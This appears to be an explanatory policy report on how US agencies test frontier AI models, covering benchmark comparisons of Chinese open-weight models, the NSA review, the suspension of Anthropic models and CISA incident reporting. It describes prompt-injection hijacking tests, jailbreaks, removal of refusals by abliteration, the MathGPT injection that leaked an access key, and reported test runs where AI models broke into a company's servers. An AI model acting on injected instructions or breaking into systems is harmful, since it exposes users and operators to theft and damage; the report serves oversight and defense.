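- On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.
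- On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles, it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the puzzles.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it on par with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

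V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks that require it to act and correct its own mistakes. Leaked answers to other tests could explain why it did worse on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks few outsiders have seen. But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public website.

The 2025 result on cost had mostly reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. It had chosen GPT-5.4 mini by ruling out American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill). That is a sensible way to find the closest competitor, but it leaves out the expensive models that many buyers use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,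 from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both always solved, and reports that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams. The method treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

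1. CAISI assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. Much as in the mixed model in NIST AI 800-3, the logarithm of the odds of success is θ − δ, so the model has a 50% chance when the two are equal.
2. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. For V4 Pro it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gave each of the five fields equal weight.
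3. It puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.
4. It plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country.
5. It looks at how much earlier American models reached the level of the Chinese one.

V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. So on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

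The statistical error in the lag is fairly small. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 some eight months later, the top American score rose by nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way corresponds to about half a month.

The choice of tests matters more, because a different mix of fields would give a different lag. A single score summarizes the ability of a model that gets 97% on one mathematics set and 32% on hacking puzzles. Mathematics has a fifth of the weight, although all four models scored at least 90% on every mathematics set, so those tests now barely distinguish them.

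Progress has also been less steady than the straight line shows. Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 999, so more than half of the 460-point rise came in the last few months. A Chinese model released just after such a jump will be further behind in ability than its lag in months suggests.

### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gives these scores, in per cent:

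| Benchmark | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attack development) | 41 | 21 | – | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 285 | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Not stated | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 489 | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
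| FrontierScience | Not stated | 75 | 74 | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Not stated | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics, three sets | 143 | 96–99 | 96–97 | 96–97 | 96–100 | 95–100 |

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. In ExploitBench, each task starts from a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model being tested tries to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack, and earns credit for each of up to 16 capabilities the exploit achieves.

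CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It put the model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That places GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. On PortBench, the coding test that no developer could have trained on, CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

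The overall lag was two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but some of the improvement could come from a change in the tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than its Chinese rivals. CAISI ran it as an agent in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, then used the most effective ones on another set. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one attacker task and one route of attack.

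GLM-5.2's safeguards had a large gap. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, and public jailbreaks often made its answers to those questions less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI set it, which ask for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. These tests give only a lower bound on misuse, because anyone running an open-weight model can alter the weights to remove its refusals altogether, a technique called abliteration.

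### The joint exercise on Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and uses two main tests.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

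The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole route in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

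That single success matters more than the average if an attacker can try ten times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that a route existed, so the result is weak evidence about how Kimi K3 would perform against well-guarded networks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

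CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench six days earlier, not 24%. The ranking is the same either way, but scores can differ by this much between reports. The joint estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the others because it relies on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3

The newest model evaluation on NIST's list of CAISI updates is of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Baptista and Chen reported. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai said it would strengthen the safeguards before releasing the model to the public about two weeks later, and would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users.

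CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the results are consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop an exploit.

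If Z.ai's score is right, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's result on ExploitBench within two months and came close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Anyone could therefore get a model with similar ability and weak safeguards a few months later.

### Do other estimates of the lag agree?

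In July 2026, UK AISI published a separate study of two of the same models. It gave them 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to compare GLM-5.3 with other models.

| Model | Estimate by | Skills | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
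| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | 7 or more |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields tested | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |

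UK AISI's results for GLM-5.2 provide the closest check on CAISI's. Both institutes found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, using mostly different tasks. They work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but UK AISI has no reason to favor American companies. Their estimates for V4 Pro are harder to compare because CAISI's covers four fields besides hacking.

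UK AISI found that open-weight models fell further behind on the simulated network than on short tasks, though it treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities because it made no special effort to optimize their performance. In its earlier internal tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by mid-2026.

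Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 appears to show a longer lag than the earlier figure of four months, but a difference in how the lag was measured may explain part of the increase. A lag measured up to a model's release date is fixed, while one measured up to the present grows until a better model comes out. Mythos Preview appeared about four months before GLM-5.3 and about six months before Barry's estimate in October, so the lag depends on which end date is used.

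### Could someone else repeat the tests?

CAISI follows much of the advice in its own draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. For GLM-5.2, it names the software that ran the agents, the token limit for most of the agent tests and the numerical precision at which it ran the model. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also reports that Z.ai's recommended prompt raised the mathematics scores by 5–10%.

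A university with enough computing power could therefore repeat most of the public benchmarks on GLM-5.2. Repeating the tests on the closed American models would be harder. CAISI tested those models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not count as failures, and the public can't get those versions.

CAISI keeps PortBench, the hijacking test and the safeguard tests private to prevent leaks, so no one else can repeat them. Yet much of the evidence that Chinese developers overstate their models' coding ability comes from PortBench. CAISI could disclose more without revealing the questions. It does not state how many tasks PortBench has or how many biology questions it asked, and it has not published transcripts, although AI 800-2 lists doing so as an emerging practice. In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its lag method "in the near future",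 but the July report has only a one-page appendix on it.

The V4 Pro report is less detailed. It gives a margin of error for the combined ability scores but not for the individual benchmarks, and it does not state how many hacking puzzles V4 Pro attempted.

In the security tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, while the American models had the filters that their developers provide to the public. This comparison is fair for a company choosing between hosting GLM-5.2 itself and paying for an American service, but it is less informative about the models themselves. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results.

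### Why are the reports about Chinese models?

Since CAISI got its new mission in June 2025, every assessment of an individual model that NIST lists has been of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. This invites the criticism that the reports serve trade policy, and the Commerce Department has done little to discourage it. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department promotes American exports and controls which advanced chips China may buy.

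CAISI has good practical reasons for publishing the evaluations it does. It can download and test open-weight models without asking the developer, whereas it gets closed American models early, and with safeguards removed, under agreements that keep much of what it learns confidential. The AI Action Plan also specifically directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

CAISI's findings don't read like propaganda. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its nearest American competitor and that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. It would probably have left those results out if it wanted only to discourage buyers. UK AISI's estimates of the lag are also similar to CAISI's.

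Confidentiality can't rule out all reporting on closed American models, because CAISI already publishes their scores when it needs a comparison for a Chinese model. CAISI could also test OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model, as freely as it tests DeepSeek's. It included gpt-oss in the 2025 comparison but has never published a report on it.

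## How does the government test frontier models before release?

The government tests frontier models before release through two voluntary channels. CAISI has testing agreements with individual developers, and Executive Order 14409 created a separate review in which the NSA's director judges models' hacking abilities. Outsiders know little about either. The administration finished the rules for the review in August 2026 but has refused to publish them. It has also acted outside both channels once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models and Anthropic took them offline worldwide.

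### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's predecessor signed the first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. A developer may change a model's safeguards late, so access after release lets testers check the version customers use. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers also let CAISI test some models with safeguards switched off.

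The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for any public account of the testing. They also left out some frontier developers. Apart from the scores CAISI publishes for comparison with Chinese models, outsiders therefore can't tell what it found, how much time it had to test a particular model, or whether the developer fixed anything as a result.

This confidentiality probably helps CAISI get access to models, because companies might stop volunteering them if they expected the government to publish the models' failures. But it also means a hospital choosing between two American models can't use the government's test results for either.

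CAISI continued to publish reports after June 2026, including ones on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. However, the agreements give it no power to delay a release, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention it. Under section 3 of the order, other agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the review, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST about individual models.

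### The review under Executive Order 14409

By early May 2026 the White House was preparing to vet powerful new models, although Trump had taken office promising to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to models that could find software flaws very quickly and precisely, starting with Anthropic's Mythos. Trump postponed an order in May and signed a lighter version on 2 June. He cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

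Section 3 of the order sets out the review:

1. **Benchmarking.** Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. They may share the results with developers and researchers.
2. **Designation.** The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold, which would make it a covered frontier model. He consults the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
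3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk apply.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose the organisations that get the model early. The purpose is partly to protect critical infrastructure. For example, a utility could use the model to find flaws in its own software before attackers have anything as good.

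The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin as early as 30 January, two months before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so the developer could also offer three days of access.

Under the order, developers give the government access to models that the NSA has already designated, but the NSA can hardly designate a model without testing it. Developers can "engage" the government about a model still under development, but the order does not specify what access that involves.

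Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This bar applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws.

| Feature | CAISI's agreements | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks tested | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
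| Timing of access | Before and after public release (2024 terms) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who judges the result | CAISI | The NSA's director |
| What the public can see | American models' scores in reports on Chinese models | The order, but not the framework, the tests or the list of partners |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

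Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

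Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, a limited version of the more powerful Mythos 5, that week. It cut off all users because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

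The directive did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking it to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account of the evidence against its own product, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment.

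In late June the department allowed a limited group of American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the directive.

It is hard to tell what changed in between. During the talks, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Afterwards, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Another developer could not tell from either statement whether its own model would be acceptable.

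Voluntary testing did not prevent any of this. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But red-teaming can't prove that no jailbreak exists, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal one.

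The government therefore has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before it restricts a model. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify restrictions, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models almost entirely. Anthropic is probably right about narrow jailbreaks in general, although one could still be serious if it unlocked a dangerous ability. The NSA's benchmark would not resolve this question, because it is meant to measure how capable a model is at hacking, while the June dispute was about how well the safeguards held.

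### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House did not release the document or disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

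The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to review it. Forlini (2026) called the version they saw the current draft, so it may not have been final. She also reported that the White House had no plans to make it public.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) that the review would not cover open models. According to the headline of The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), published the same day, the administration was considering including them.

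If the exemption for open-weight models stands, the review mainly gives defenders a short head start, because open-weight models were only months behind the leading models in hacking during 2026. An exemption would be understandable, since Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to the NSA and an American developer might resent a burden that its Chinese rivals avoid.

### What the lawsuit has produced

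Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked for the text, the names of participants, the terms, the legal basis and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or the threshold.

The White House's science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly all of the substance. The pages did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussions.

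On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. It did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter covered 30 records with a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

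- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The emails in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The index also shows that they have treated at least one model as covered. A seven-page framework has little room for technical detail, so the tests are presumably described in other documents.

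In August a White House official conceded that the framework was unclassified, but reportedly added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. In October the government withheld it partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects only properly classified information. Either the official was wrong, or somebody classified all or part of the document later. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

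In a separate, more recent arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House in late September, which covers independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, the government and the companies set deadlines for the commitment's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

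The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord is not legally binding, and the audits will not replace a government test because each company hires its own auditor.

### Is the review really voluntary?

Compliance with the order is voluntary on paper, since a developer that ignores it breaks no law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He has since introduced a bill that would make NSA review mandatory.

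Lawyers who advise companies are less sure that the review will stay voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme can become the expected standard of care once most large companies have joined it. A developer that stayed out might then have to explain to customers, insurers or a court why it skipped a test its competitors took. An analysis on Mondaq also cites the risk of national security scrutiny and concludes that participation may be close to mandatory.

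The suspension of Anthropic's models makes this argument much stronger. Developers now know that the Commerce Department can restrict a released model on a Friday evening, and working with the government beforehand probably looks like an easy way to reduce that risk, even though it did not protect Anthropic. Protect Democracy's complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners that the government had vetted. That allegation is made "on information and belief", so it is weaker evidence than the directive.

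Section 3 does not give the executive branch the power to choose which companies can release their products, but some critics go further than the evidence. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, says the executive branch is now making that choice. The framework might describe informal pressure that comes close to such a power, but nobody outside the government and the participating companies can check.

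### The case for classified tests

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. The tasks could leak into training data, which is why CAISI keeps its own coding test private. A company that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it.

Publishing hacking tests can also help the attackers whom the review is meant to hinder, because a task that separates a dangerous model from a merely competent one may depend on an unpatched flaw or a little-known attack method. The NSA can draw on such material because of its intelligence work.

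Secrecy also creates problems for participating companies. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria before they take effect. A foreign developer may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency.

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. These arguments are much weaker for withholding the procedure than for withholding the benchmark. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that the benchmark may need to be classified but told The Daily Signal that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". NIST also regularly publishes drafts that it expects to change.

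The government has a better argument for withholding the names of trusted partners. It told Protect Democracy that the names come from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted. Publishing them could also show attackers which organisations have a powerful hacking tool. Neither reason justifies keeping the selection criteria secret.

In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. Pressure had grown after a July test in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

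According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed reports on that attack within about six weeks, but safety researchers still can't find out whether the government's review tests for anything similar.

Secrecy may also affect competition. The companies that have read the rules are the big ones, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and open-source developers largely missed the preview. If a large security firm had a month's early access to a model that finds flaws in software, a smaller rival would be at a real disadvantage and would not know how to apply for the same access.

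### Proposed remedies and what they would cost

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it. If the tests contain a technical mistake, no qualified outsider could catch it. Another conflict of interest may add to the problem, because the NSA is judging the risks of tools that it probably wants to use. On 5 June, according to the Congressional Research Service, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

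As a remedy, the federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme under which the government approves cloud services for its own use. The centres don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

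An extra assessor would require more time and money. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the bigger problem, since the assessor's work could use up part of a window of at most 30 days.

The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government. Under the proposal, the defence department, which includes the NSA, would designate them. They could still catch a badly designed test, which is the federation's main concern, but they may be less willing to challenge a designation that the NSA strongly favours.

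The federation wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital network could then see whether it qualifies, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria in an appeal. The reform would cost little but might be slow. NIST's guidance on misuse risk has been in its second draft since January 2025, while developers now release new models every few months. NIST could start with a short interim list and take comments afterwards.

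Independent assessors and public criteria would not settle what outsiders can learn from the access they get. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful when companies have promised to let outside evaluators in. The same question applies to government testers. They learn little from thirty days with a model if they can't switch off its safeguards or give it the tools an attacker would use, and their results are hard to rely on if nobody else sees how they got them.

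The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that the review could miss dangerous models. This could happen if a developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the testers run out of time. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems attractive to attackers. Because the order relies on existing budgets, it is unclear what resources the agencies have for the benchmarking.

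The service does not make recommendations, but it says Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release. Keeping the review voluntary costs nothing up front but leaves all three gaps open. A requirement would close the first gap, but Congress would have to define publicly which models are covered, pay for enough testers and accept some delayed releases. A requirement would also have little effect on a Chinese company that posts its model weights online.

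A statute could at least replace improvised action, like that taken by Commerce in June, with a set procedure. Anthropic wrote on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. That is a notable concession from a company that had just lost access to its own best models, though it presumably expects to do well under such a process.

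## What happens when an AI system is attacked?

An organisation whose AI system is attacked handles most of the problem itself but can ask CISA for help. CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) explains what to report and what CISA does with a report. Using the playbook is voluntary, but a 2022 law requires some operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, whether or not AI is involved. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about threats, but Congress now renews it for only a few months at a time. Since July 2026 the government has also run a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which takes reports of software flaws that AI has found but not reports of attacks.

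### Where the playbook came from

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's partnership with technology companies, infrastructure operators and other governments. In 2024 it held two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through how they would respond to an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June, and Scale AI hosted the second in San Francisco in September. About 150 people from federal agencies, companies and foreign governments contributed to the playbook through this work. Contributors included the FBI, the NSA's AI Security Center, OpenAI, Microsoft and Scale AI.

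According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and where company and government plans fell short. In the second exercise, it tested a draft of the playbook on AI companies and on infrastructure firms that were adding AI to their operations. The organisations that tested the draft before publication mostly had their own security teams. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a wider audience, which includes infrastructure operators outside the JCDC and organisations that only use AI.

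### What counts as an incident

CISA defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The definition also covers any other system that the AI system enables or creates, and the information stored on any of these systems.

This covers the theft of a model's weights and an attack on a hospital's scheduling software through the AI model that runs it. It can also cover a near miss, because the danger only has to be imminent. If the bank in the earlier example found hidden instructions in a customer's PDF before the assistant read them, it would have something worth reporting.

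The playbook doesn't cover AI safety. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice because it was badly trained, the problem may be serious, but it isn't an AI cybersecurity incident. The distinction is less clear when an agent breaks into a system without anyone telling it to, which a later section covers.

### From a report to a response

1. **Handling restrictions.** The company first decides who may see the information and whether CISA may name it as the source. It marks the report using the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide. Red is for the named recipients only. Amber allows recipients to share within their own organisation and with clients who need to know, and a stricter version leaves out the clients. Green is for the wider security community, and Clear has no limit.
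2. **The report.** A checklist covers what happened, how the company found out, which systems and models the attacker affected, what techniques the attacker used, and what the company has done so far. A company can send an incomplete report and add to it later.
3. **Validation and enrichment.** CISA checks the report and compares it with what it already knows from other companies, agencies and foreign partners. One strange prompt in a log may mean little until a second company reports the same one.
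4. **Defensive action.** CISA can warn likely victims, publish an advisory, help other organisations detect the attack, or work with a vendor on a fix.
5. **Enhanced coordination.** If routine work isn't enough, for example because the attack affects many organisations, CISA can bring the relevant companies and agencies together to share analysis and agree on a response.

In the first step, a company may want to mark its report Red to protect its reputation, but then CISA can't use the details to warn anyone else. It would often be better to split the report, marking the company's name and internal logs Amber and the technical signs of the attack Green. The Traffic Light Protocol is only a convention, so a company that needs legally enforceable secrecy has to get it from a contract or a statute.

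### What a developer would report: MathGPT

CISA illustrates the checklist with MathGPT, a case from MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base. MathGPT was a public web application that answered maths questions using OpenAI's GPT-3. Language models were then poor at arithmetic but fairly good at writing programs, so MathGPT had GPT-3 turn each question into Python code and ran it to get the answer. A user found that he could type instructions in place of a question, and MathGPT would run the resulting code. He told the developers, who fixed the problem.

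The table shows, in condensed form, what the developer could have reported.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A user made the application run code of his choice |
| Discovery | The user disclosed it to the developer |
| Affected system | A public web application that runs code written by GPT-3 |
| Technique | Prompt injection, with its ATLAS number |
| Actual impact | The user obtained the application's GPT-3 access key and other settings, and could make the application stop responding |
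| Possible impact | A hostile user could have spent the developer's budget for GPT-3 queries |
| Response so far | Replaced the key and filtered certain prompts |
| Others at risk | Any application that runs code from a language model without isolating it |
| Handling | A Traffic Light marking, a contact, and whether CISA may name the developer |

Most of these entries would look the same for an attack on an ordinary web application, but the technique is unusual. The attacker needed only English sentences, so a security team that searched its logs for malicious code would have found nothing suspicious in what he typed.

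The entry on others at risk is probably the most useful one to CISA. MathGPT was a small application, and its developer could deal with the damage without federal help. But many companies now let models write and run code, and some presumably keep access keys where that code can read them. These companies would learn more from a short warning about this design than from a list of the prompts the attacker used. The developer's prompt filter is a weaker fix than running the code in a sandbox that holds no keys.

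### When routine work is not enough: PyTorch

In late December 2022, an attacker compromised some copies of PyTorch, a free software library for building and training AI models. The attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository under the same name as a component that PyTorch needed. For about five days, people who installed a test version of PyTorch on Linux, but not the stable version, could receive the malicious package instead of the real one. The malicious package sent information from their machines to the attacker.

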